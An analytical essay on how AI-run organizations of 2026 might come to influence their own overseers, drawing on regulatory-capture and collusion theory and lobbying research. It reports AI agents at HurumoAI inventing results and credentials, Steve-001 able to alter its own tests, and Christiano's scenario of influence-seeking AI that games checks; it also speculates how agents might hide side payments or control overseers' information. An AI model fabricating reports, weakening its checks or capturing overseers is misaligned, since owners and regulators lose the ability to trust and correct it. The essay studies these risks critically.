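# AI-run organizations acquiring influence over their own overseers

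## What does it mean for an AI-run organization to gain influence over its overseers?

An AI-run organization is one where AI systems make most of the operating decisions, though people own it or are legally responsible for it. Several small ones operated in 2026, including a gift shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and three online businesses. Like any firm, an AI-run organization answers to people who take no part in its daily work, such as directors, auditors, inspectors, courts and sometimes reporters. Human-run firms routinely try to influence these people, mostly by lawful means. When an AI-run organization does the same, its owners may have asked for it, or the AI systems may be pursuing something the owners never asked for. In the second case, the people being influenced are also the ones who should notice the problem.

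Suppose the residents of a block of flats own the building through an association, which hands most of its work to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email and a payment card. The agents choose plumbers, chase late fees and schedule repairs, while a resident signs the contracts. The association is now an AI-run organization. The residents are its principals, the people on whose behalf it is supposed to act. An overseer is anyone entitled to check, correct or stop the organization, such as the fire inspector who can order the residents to clear a stairwell.

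An organization drifts when its conduct moves away from what its principals direct or would approve. Drift can happen without anyone intending it. If residents want a dry roof but the agents' instructions reward closing repair tickets quickly, the agents may start closing tickets before anyone has mended the leak. Entrenchment is action that makes an organization or its management harder to correct, replace or shut down. For example, the agents might move every supplier account into a system that only they can operate, so that switching them off would mean a winter without heating. Either can occur without the other. The early ticket closures end when a resident complains loudly enough, so they are drift without entrenchment. Entrenchment isn't drift when the owners want it, as when a founding family writes rules that protect its chosen manager from a hostile buyer.

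### Internal and external overseers

The association also has an accountant, who reviews the books each spring. She is an internal overseer because she acts for the principals, as do a company's board and the auditor it appoints. The fire inspector is an external overseer because he acts for the public, including the neighbours, whose building could also catch fire.

If the agents persuade the city to drop a rule against bicycles in hallways, they may be serving the residents faithfully, since the residents wanted the change and it saves them money, though the neighbours carry the extra risk. If the agents instead persuade the accountant to ignore a row of odd invoices, the residents lose the person who would have told them where their money went. It is hard to think of an instruction from the residents that would explain this.

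An AI-run organization can gain influence over a regulator while fully obeying its owners. That influence may do the public great harm, as in regulatory capture, where industry influence turns regulation away from the public interest. But it is weak evidence that the organization has drifted from its owners' goals. Influence over the owners' own auditor works against the owners, and is much stronger evidence that whoever runs the organization no longer shares their goals.

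The line is not always clear. A majority owner may want a pliable auditor in order to mislead minority shareholders, which serves one principal at the expense of the others. Some external overseers also protect owners as well as the public. A securities regulator pursues false accounts partly for investors' sake, so a manager who weakens its inquiries harms the people he works for. In both cases, one has to ask whose interests the overseer was protecting and whether those people agreed to the influence.

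### The AI-run organizations of 2026

Steve-001 is a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses. Its maker, the San Francisco startup Skyfall AI, bought all three and announced the system in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that monthly revenue had risen 127.7% at one business and was 3% below its level at purchase at a second, while the third was too new to judge. Skyfall AI's own release described the second result more favorably, saying revenue had "stabilized" after five years of decline.

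All these figures come from the company that built the system. The growth at the first business covers a quarter, but Steve had run the two older businesses for "over two months", so some of the growth may have happened before Steve took over. Skyfall does not compare the results with those of a similar business run by humans. It planned a public dashboard for each business under an anonymous name, so outsiders cannot check the revenue against the business's accounts.

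Skyfall chose to describe a small failure, in which a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing the same deployment back and forth during a website update. One of them lacked the access to do it. Steve then changed its own harness, the code and instructions that surround the underlying models, so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

People kept more authority than Skyfall first advertised. In July, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the company planned to leave humans only the legal and regulatory duties: signing acquisition documents, setting up banking, and filing taxes. By November, a human owner set the direction and approved the most important decisions. Skyfall's "policy engine" checks each proposed action against a list of rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval, or blocks it. For example,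 an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and ask to review larger ones.

According to Skyfall AI's description, the policy engine applies both rules set by the owner and rules "learnt over time", and Steve can change which tests check its own results. The company states that all such changes must stay within the owner's limits, but it does not explain how an owner would review a learnt rule or find out that a test had become easier to pass. The rules and tests could therefore drift without anyone deciding that they should, though the description gives no evidence that they have.

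HurumoAI began as an experiment by the journalist Evan Ratliff, who recorded it for his podcast. He was co-chief executive with an AI agent called Kyle, and other agents headed technology, marketing and human resources. As Rock-Torcivia reported in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (2026), within three months the agents had built a working prototype of Sloth Surf, an app that browses the web for people who want to procrastinate. By May 2026 it had some users and no revenue.

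The agents' reports were unreliable. Ash, the agent in charge of technology, described in detail a 40% gain in mobile performance when no development work had been done. Ratliff estimated that the agents made up a tenth of what they told him, and whatever an agent made up went into memory and came back later as fact. After he joked about a company offsite, the agents sent more than 150 messages in two hours and used up $30 of credit before he shut them down. He had to check the work constantly, and the agents mostly stopped working unless he prompted them.

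False reports to the one person able to correct a company weaken oversight, whatever their cause. But nothing in the episode suggests that the agents meant to weaken it. Their errors were scattered, and a system protecting its position would presumably have been more selective. Kyle invented a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment, and the marketing agent fired a human intern by voicemail, then messaged her as if she still worked there.

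Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents with real money, runs the shop and the café. *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, describes the lab as building autonomous organizations "without humans in the loop", and co-founder Lukas Petersson talked to Fortune (2026) about having zero human "decision-makers". For the shop, Andon Market, the lab signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set prices and hours, and hired the staff.

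The shop has not made a profit. Soon after it opened in April, it was down about $13,000, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which referred to a local newspaper's visit, described no customers and fast losses in its headline.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes the best-documented decision at the shop, a dismissal. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Lab staff eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and the staff reviewed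 the recommendation and carried it out. Despite the claims in the profile, humans both prompted the decision and carried it out. The lab is also the legal employer of everyone in the shop, on guaranteed pay.

The Stockholm café, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini, has done no better. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (AP, 2026) reported that the café made more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, having spent much of the money on setup. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded revenue.

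The lab asked for profit and got none, but these losses may not be drift. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the San Francisco shop beyond marketing for the startup behind it. If he is even partly right, a shop that loses money and makes headlines is giving its principal what it wants. The lab itself calls the café a controlled experiment. To say that an organization has departed from what its principals would approve, one has to know what that is, and written instructions are an imperfect guide.

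### Why influence might grow as people leave

In all these cases a person can still shut the system down. The worry about larger AI-run organizations rests on theory, and the fullest statement of it is about whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human preferences tolerably well, though nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems responsive deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also simply by supplying the labour and thought that the systems cannot run without. For example, a state funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content, but it would have much less reason to do so if its revenue came from taxes on AI profits.

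As AI takes over the work, the second kind of influence fades. This also weakens the first kind, because a strike has no force when the employer can run without the strikers. Competition speeds this up, since a firm that insists on close human supervision may lose to one that does not. The systems also affect one another. For example, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from replacing people to spend part of their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement.

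In that last step, regulators would come under heavier pressure each year even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. The argument therefore implies growing influence over external overseers, but not that the AI systems inside any one firm will drift from their owner's aims. With some care, it can be extended to internal overseers. An auditor of a human firm relies on clerks who remember a strange payment and managers who refuse to sign. If AI agents replace those employees, the auditor has only the records that the agents keep.

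The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a different route in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Developers train AI systems by searching through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. This search may find a system that seeks influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well because pleasing the people who run the training is a good way to gain influence, so training may fail to remove it. Once in use, the system would have reason to look helpful and to game any checks people applied. Christiano compared the pattern to corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies, and he did not claim to know how often training would produce it.

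In Christiano's account, the overseers are targets from the start, especially the internal ones, because they can replace the system. A compromised auditor fits his argument much better than the other one, while a rise in lobbying fits both equally well.

Both face a serious objection. Many people control institutions that don't need their labour. Shareholders can dismiss a company's management without doing any work for the company, and pensioners keep their votes and property. Their control comes from law, which stays in force when the workforce changes. An owner whose AI agents follow instructions could even use some of them to monitor the rest, which would leave her better informed than most shareholders have ever been. Christiano's argument then holds only if influence-seeking is common enough and well enough hidden to survive that monitoring, and nobody has shown that it is.

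Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions will not be enough, because the incentives acting on whole institutions can still pull them away from human interests. AI could also take over the jobs of the judges, clerks and police officers who enforce an owner's rights. But this reply concerns a late stage, when AI has spread through the state. For a single firm under working courts, the objection seems stronger to me, and the businesses of 2026 give it limited support, since people hold the leases, the bank accounts and the employment contracts. The link between dependence and responsiveness also remains a conjecture, since, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, no one has ever seen a society without it.

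### Four suspected signs

Four kinds of conduct come up repeatedly as possible signs that an organization is escaping its overseers' control. One is lobbying external overseers and the legislators who give them their authority. Another is cultivating auditors and regulators through hospitality, job prospects or friendliness. Managers can also shape a board's agenda by deciding what directors read and how late in a meeting they discuss difficult items. Finally, an organization can fund its overseers through fees, grants or loaned staff.

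Healthy human firms do all four. This matters because an indicator of drift is an observable fact that is more likely if an organization has drifted than if it has not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one organization in ten has drifted, and 90% of drifted organizations lobby, compared with 80% of the rest. Learning that an organization lobbies then raises the probability that it has drifted from 10% to about 11%. If 30% of drifted organizations pressure their own auditor, compared with 1% of the rest, learning that an organization does this raises the probability from 10% to about 77%.

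None of the accounts of Steve-001, HurumoAI or Andon Labs' shops describes an agent doing any of the four on its own initiative. This is only weak reassurance, because a few press reports and company statements cannot rule out cases elsewhere, and a café with fewer than ten purchases a day has little reason or money to lobby.

The closest any of them comes is a routine permit application. Mona applied to the Swedish police for permission to put tables outside the café and attached a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back, and a later version succeeded. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, objected that the experiment was wasting the time of people who had never agreed to take part, and wanted a human to approve any outbound action that affects others. The police, an external overseer, did their job, but the episode took up some of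 their working time and required almost no effort from the applicant. An organization that can produce applications so easily could become a burden on a small office without trying to influence anyone.

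## How does an overseer come to serve the organization it oversees?

Scholars disagree about how much industry influence counts as regulatory capture. In a 2006 review quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó defined it broadly as any process through which special interests affect what the state does. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. If a residents' association persuades the city to allow bicycles in hallways, that counts as capture under the broad definition. Under the narrow one, someone would have to show that the new rule harms the public and that the association's influence produced it.

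The narrow definition is harder to apply, but it does not classify every successful letter to a regulator as improper influence. Economists and lawyers developed most of the theory with government agencies in mind, but much of it applies equally well to auditors and boards.

### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. Readers have associated him with the phrase "regulatory capture" ever since, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not appear in the article.

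Stigler's leading example was the American limit on oil imports, which by his figures cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. Few people would study oil policy for a week to save $25, but a refiner with millions at stake will pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions every year. A legislator who opposed the limits would have faced a well-funded rival at the next election and gained few votes in return. Stigler also drew on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a compact group can organize more easily than a large, scattered one (ProMarket, 2021).

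The oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but it took import quotas, which were more wasteful. Stigler's explanation was that cash would have drawn new refiners into the business to claim a share, while quotas could be given only to existing firms. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may compete with it. By his account, the federal board that regulated airlines had not let any new trunk carrier start since 1938.

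Stigler also tested his theory on the weight limits that every American state set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. He expected looser limits in three kinds of state: those where farmers owned many trucks, those where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear, and those with good roads. The data for 48 states fitted this pattern. The three factors accounted for about half the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler called all three statistically significant, but for six-wheel trucks the effect of road quality could not be distinguished from chance. An official who cared only about the public's highways would also have considered road quality, so part of the result fits the view Stigler was attacking. A further test, on when states began to license barbers,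 dentists and other occupations, gave even weaker results, which he admitted were not robust.

Economists had long denounced the federal railroad commission for favouring railroads, which Stigler thought was as pointless as denouncing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that anyone who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward its members for something other than serving the railroads.

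### Why capture is usually partial

Some industries do not get what they want. Stigler mentioned the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and noted that even the oil import quotas were not what the biggest firms would have chosen. The smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had votes and sympathy out of proportion to their output.

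In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman turned such observations into a more general theory. In it, an official seeks political support from both an industry that wants high prices and customers who want low ones, and so allows prices to rise only partway. Suppose it costs a ferry company $5 to carry a passenger, 100 people travel each day at that fare, and every extra dollar drives five of them away. Raising the fare from $5 to $6 earns the company $95 a day and costs passengers $97.50. If the company is better organized than its passengers, the official gains support by allowing the increase.

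The company's profit peaks at a fare of $15. But raising the fare from $14 to $15 adds only $5 to its daily profit and costs passengers $52.50. To approve that increase, the official would have to care more than ten times as much about the company's money as about the passengers'. Most officials will settle on a fare below $15 but above the one that is best for the public.

Peltzman later moderated Stigler's thesis in the same way. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepted that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, which can spread the cost of drug trials or bank reporting over more sales. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) also warns against concluding that regulation always does more harm than the problem it addresses.

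Partial capture is harder to recognize than complete capture. A building inspector who fines the association twice a year looks independent, even if she has stopped asking about the one defect that would be expensive to repair. Counting the decisions that go against an organization is therefore a poor test of whether it has gained influence, unless one also knows which decisions mattered most to it.

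### The price of an honest report

Stigler and Peltzman mainly studied bargains between industries and politicians. But legislatures and owners also hire people to watch on their behalf, and those people can make deals too. The standard model of such deals comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper published as a journal article in 1986. The paper shows how coalitions inside an organization can reduce both the effort put into supervision and the flow of information to the top. Its model has a principal, a supervisor who reports to the principal, and a supervised party, which economists call the agent. I will call this party the manager, to avoid confusion with AI agents.

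Suppose the manager of the block of flats has given an overpriced contract to a friend, and the accountant finds the invoice. Keeping it from the residents is worth 100 to him, so he would spend up to 100 on her silence. Secret payments are wasteful, though. He cannot simply add cash to her fee, so he might hire her nephew, a favour that she values at less than it costs him. If 60% of what he spends reaches her, his best offer is worth 60 to her. The residents can defeat it by paying her at least 60 whenever she hands over such evidence. (At exactly 60 she gains nothing either way, and the model assumes that she reports.)

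The reward needed for honest reporting equals the value of hiding the fact multiplied by the share of a side payment that reaches the manager. If hiding the fact is worth 100 and she finds a better route for the payment, such as a consulting contract, that lets 90% through, the reward must be 90. This may exceed what the evidence is worth to the residents. If each report saves them 80, a reward of 60 leaves them 20 better off, but a reward of 90 would leave them 10 worse off, so they would do better to tolerate the side deal.

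These results depend on several assumptions:

- The manager and the accountant can rely on each other to keep a bargain that no court would enforce.
- She can hide evidence but cannot forge it. If she could, the reward would tempt her to invent invoices.
- The residents know what the manager stands to gain and how much of a side payment gets through, and they keep their promise to pay.
- She cares only about money and does not mind risk.

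The last assumption is unfair to most accountants, many of whom would report the invoice without a reward. The 60 is the amount needed to keep an unscrupulous one honest. The example also simplifies the original theory. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design*, whose abstract is reproduced in a 2004 posting, traces the version with a given loss on side payments to work Tirole published in 1992. In the original 1986 model, the supervisor dislikes risk. A reward that depends on finding something makes her income uncertain, so the principal has to balance preventing collusion against her wish for a steady salary.

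The manager can also offer the accountant a favour before she finds anything, on condition that she stops looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended the theory to cover this. Suppose a proper search takes time worth 5 to her and turns up the invoice once in four attempts. The manager loses 25 on average if she searches, so he can offer her a favour worth 15 not to. She then has reason to search only if a one-in-four chance of the reward makes up for both the lost favour and her time, which requires a reward of at least 80. The reward of 60 that was enough to make her report evidence she already had is no longer enough. This deal is also harder to catch, because she has no invoice to hide and the only trace is an audit that found nothing.

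In 1991 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied the model to a legislature, a regulatory agency and a firm. Their main remedy was to reduce what the firm gains by hiding information. If the value of hiding a fact falls from 100 to 50, the reward needed for reporting it falls from 60 to 30. In utility regulation, this means letting a firm keep less of the money it saves by cutting costs. A firm that keeps all of its savings has a strong reason to cut costs, but an equally strong reason to hide how easily it can cut them. Weaker incentives reduce the reward needed to prevent capture, but they also make the firm less efficient.

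The same calculation applies to a regulator as to the accountant, though the owners may then side with the manager. AI agents could change one number in it by making side payments more efficient. A system that places hundreds of small orders a month could presumably steer a few to a supervisor's relatives at little extra cost, and each order would look normal. But such a system may also keep better records than a manager who pays in cash, which would make the orders easier to trace. It is not known which effect would be stronger.

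### Threats in place of payments

An organization can also punish overseers for being honest. In 2003 Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella modelled officials who want to be re-elected and would choose good policies if left alone. If an interest group can harass them, some choose bad policies even though nobody has paid them.

Suppose the manager threatens the accountant with a lawsuit that would cost her 60. The residents must pay her at least 60 to report, as they did when he offered a favour. If he offers the favour and makes the threat together, they must pay 120. But a bribe that works costs him 100 each time, while a threat that works costs him almost nothing, because she gives in and he never has to sue.

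A man who threatens to sue his accountant if she reports him has trouble making the threat credible, because once she has reported him, a lawsuit costs him money and does not make the information secret again. Suing makes sense mainly as a warning to the next accountant, so threats should be most convincing from organizations that expect to face many overseers over many years. A successful threat leaves very little evidence, since there is no payment and no lawsuit, so newspaper reports of intimidation probably over-represent cases where somebody resisted.

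### Control of information

Overseers depend on information, and the organizations they oversee usually have most of it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper critical of central AI regulation, argues that regulators can be captured without corruption because they find it hard not to defer to a firm that knows far more than they do.

The law professor Wendy Wagner described a related problem in 2010, which she called information capture. American agencies generally have to invite and consider comments on a proposed rule before issuing it. Well-resourced participants can gain an advantage by submitting a very large volume of technical material. A small charity may have something useful to say about part of an engineering appendix but lack the resources to read the hundreds of pages before it.

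*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 American policy proposals and requests for information about AI. It used language models to extract the sources cited in each comment. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. The paper found little sign of information capture through public comments alone.

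The conclusion is reasonable for citations, but citations capture only some of the information in a comment. A company that describes how its own product works may have nothing to cite, even though the agency cannot get that knowledge elsewhere. Tran and colleagues also left out reports attached to the comments, which might contain some of the bulk that worried Wagner. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so some firms may leave the heavy documentation to their associations.

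Withholding information may work better than supplying too much of it. In interviews by Wei and colleagues, nine experts described companies managing what officials could learn, for example by saying little about how they had trained a model, while only one raised information overload. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics, where the military has more of the numbers and can always produce others.

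AI agents could reduce the work both methods take. They can produce documents as easily as Mona produced its permit application, and they could answer every question promptly while choosing which records to keep.

### Shared outlook and status

A regulator can have all the facts and still see them as the industry does. The law professor James Kwak developed this idea, called cultural capture, largely from financial regulation before the 2008 financial crisis. Wei and colleagues summarize it as working through group identity, relationships and status. A bank examiner may think of herself as a financial professional first and a public servant second. She may be slow to suspect people she meets at conferences, or feel that bankers with degrees from famous universities must understand risk better than she does. In each case, she may sincerely believe that she is already reporting honestly, so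 a reward for honest reporting would not help.

Cultural capture is difficult to prove because an examiner who agrees with a bank may have absorbed its outlook, or the bank may be right. Telling these apart requires independent evidence that she would have judged differently without contact with the bank, such as a change in her decisions after she transfers to another office.

An AI-run organization has fewer executives for an overseer to befriend or admire, but its agents can still gain status with the overseer by seeming expert. A fire inspector who believes the agents understand a building's wiring better than she does might stop checking their answers, even if they have never tried to impress her. This is still a guess for AI-run organizations, and the closest research is on companies run by people.

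### Two studies of companies that develop AI

The theories describe possible routes of influence, and two studies have examined which of these routes appear in AI policy. Both concern human-run companies, so they provide no direct evidence of how AI systems act when they make the decisions.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of possible methods of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering what officials discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, information management in 9, and status and influence over the media in 7 each.

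Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured. They mainly feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Stigler instead emphasized established firms using regulation to keep rivals out. Competition came up in only three interviews, and one economist thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

The interviews are a useful guide to what informed people worried about in early 2024, but the counts do not rank the methods by strength, because fifteen experts can mention a method that rarely works. The table may also have prompted some answers, and the sample was small and not random. The researchers left bribes and private threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant to the United States, so the absence of threats from the results is not evidence that threats are rare. The experts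 also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to agree when a policy has departed from the public interest.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, retaliation, hype and breaches of existing law, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and then settled their differences. They counted 249 instances, 79 in the shared collection and 170 in the Reuters reports. The most frequent kinds involved shaping public debate and evading or disputing the law.

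The count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and the movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters articles. The count also depends on the readers' judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but such low initial agreement suggests that another team might reach a rather different total.

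A larger problem is what counts as an "instance". A company that ignores a privacy law has broken the law, but it has not necessarily influenced anyone who enforces it. A chief executive who complains about red tape may persuade nobody. Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, neither case is capture unless it leads to a policy that harms the public. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation, but they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. The 249 cases show that journalists report a wide range of such conduct, but not whether the conduct changed any rule or how much companies gain from lobbying.

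### The knowledge that industry brings

Some influence improves regulation. A regulator who has never seen the inside of a data centre will write poor rules for one, and the people who run it can tell her which proposals would fail. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former staff of the American environmental regulator said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If keeping industry at a distance left officials ignorant, the resulting bad rules could harm the public more than the officials' independence helped it.

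Contact with industry does not prove capture, but the useful knowledge that companies offer overseers usually comes with claims that serve the companies' interests. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress real help, but they also made points that suited the company. Legislators with expert staff can separate the two, while those without such staff must accept or reject everything they are told.

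The benefit therefore depends on whether the overseer can check what she is told. If the association's agents send the fire inspector a log of every time a stairwell door failed to close, they save her days of work, provided she can still test the doors herself. If the log is all she has, they control what she knows. She can also use their information and still decide for herself what to investigate. The experts' most common worry in 2024 was agenda-setting, which a company can do by supplying accurate facts about the wrong subject.

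## How much do ordinary companies lobby, and what do they get for it?

Lobbying is one of the main ways companies give information to officials. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) defines it as privately passing information to politicians and their staff. Lobbying money pays the people who prepare and deliver the message, while a campaign contribution goes to the politician's campaign. Since 1996, American lobbyists have had to report their clients, their fees and the subjects they lobby on. These reports show what lobbying is normal for companies run by people, and we need that baseline to judge whether an AI-run organization's lobbying is unusual.

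### Who lobbies

In 2012, organizations spent about $3.5 billion lobbying the American federal government, nearly five times interest groups' annual campaign contributions. Companies and trade associations pay for most of this. An earlier estimate cited by de Figueiredo and Richter put their share at over 84%, compared with 2% for membership groups built around a cause. The total omits lobbying by people who never register, which Nagaraj looked for using location data from 179 million smartphones.

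Most companies never lobby in their own name. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 American public companies from 1998 to 2006 and found that only 10% lobbied in any of those years. Many of the others probably belonged to trade associations, whose members generally do not have to report the fees they pay.

Companies that lobbied had about four times the sales of those that did not, but among companies that lobbied, sales only weakly predicted spending. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in sales account for only about 8% of the differences in spending. Companies that lobbied spent an average of $475,000 a year, but the median was $164,000 because a few large spenders raised the average. Microsoft spent the most, $58 million over the nine years.

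Past lobbying strongly predicts present lobbying. A company that lobbied one year had a 92% chance of lobbying the next, and in a typical year 96% of the money came from companies that had also lobbied the year before. This is partly because large companies stay large. But Kerr and colleagues found that even after they allowed for such differences, having lobbied last year raised the probability of lobbying this year by 44 percentage points under one method and 65 under another. They attribute this to the cost of starting. A company has to find lobbyists, teach them its business and learn which officials will listen, and it would have to pay some of these costs again if it stopped and came back.

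In 2004, the yearly limit on H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreign workers, fell sharply because an earlier law had expired. Companies that already lobbied on other issues began lobbying on immigration, but those that had never lobbied did not start, even if they depended heavily on the visas. Among companies that lobbied in two consecutive years, 60% changed their list of issues. An AI-run organization that takes up a new issue with its existing lobbyists is therefore doing what most companies that lobby do. Hiring a first lobbyist is rarer, though many growing companies do that too.

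### Why companies do not spend more

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth. For example, a 2004 tax law let companies bring foreign profits home for a limited time at a tax rate of at most 5.25%. According to figures in the blog post *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), companies spent $283 million on lobbying and saved $62 billion. If political money were that productive, companies should have kept spending more until the last dollar brought back only about a dollar.

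Campaign contributions may buy less than people think. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed earlier research and found that only one study in four supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. A legislator from a farming district may receive money from farm groups and vote for farm subsidies, but she would probably have voted for them anyway. After Ansolabehere and colleagues accounted for such differences among legislators and their voters, they found little relationship between contributions and votes. They concluded that the real puzzle was why organized interests give at all.

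These results concern contributions, and lobbying may work differently, but they raise the possibility that some political spending serves managers rather than the company. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, mention "managerial consumption" as one reason for such spending. For example, a chief executive might enjoy dinners with senators and charge them to the shareholders. This would be a small case of drift in a company run by people, and the company's lobbying reports would look the same as any other company's.

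### What lobbying earns

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying is based on the same 2004 law. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared companies' tax savings with their lobbying spending and found a return of more than $220 for every dollar. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

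This calculation counts the whole value of the law as a return on lobbying, as if Congress would never have passed it otherwise. If Eli Lilly's lobbying raised the chance of the tax break by one percentage point, its expected gain was $20 million, or about $2.35 for each dollar it spent. The one-point figure is invented, but the real figure matters more than anything else in the calculation, and dividing savings by spending does not show it. Eli Lilly would also have received the tax break if it had left all the lobbying to others.

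Chen and colleagues studied the same law and found a return of about $32 for each extra dollar of lobbying. They looked at how much each company had increased its political spending over the previous two years and tried to isolate the part aimed at the tax break. Companies with more money abroad had more to gain and so more reason to lobby, which would make a simple comparison misleading. To correct for this, the researchers used the politics of the member of Congress to whom each company had historically given the most money. A company with a conservative ally should have needed less lobbying to win support for a tax cut, while the ally's views should not have affected how much money the company held abroad.

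This is better than simple division, but Chen and colleagues still regard it as an upper bound, partly because spending in earlier years may also have helped. The figure is also hard to interpret as the price of a law, because the tax break was open to every company with foreign profits, and a company that lobbied harder than its rivals did not get a better version of it.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tracked 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, following each one from bill to bill. Congress enacted 45 of them. Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points on average. A group would have had to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points, even with nobody lobbying against it.

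Such small effects can still be profitable because the policies are worth so much. Kang put the average value of a policy to an interested group at more than $500 million, so an effect of 1.2 percentage points is worth about $6 million, twice what the lobbying costs. She estimated an average return of 137 to 152%, compared with 22,000% for the 2004 tax break.

Her model could also explain Tullock's puzzle. Companies report their total lobbying but not how much they spend on each policy, so she assumed that they spend on each one until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. For example, a company's first meeting with a committee's staff may be worth millions and its tenth almost nothing. The company can then earn a high return on its lobbying overall and still have no reason to do more. But because the model assumes this behavior, it isn't evidence that companies actually lobby this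 way.

A single important bill can give a very different result. Rode studied the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. He compared changes in share prices with changes in the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass, to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose. The average return on lobbying exceeded 400%, and lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points. Most of Kang's 538 policies died in committee, where even heavy spending might have made little difference.

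### Why the estimates disagree

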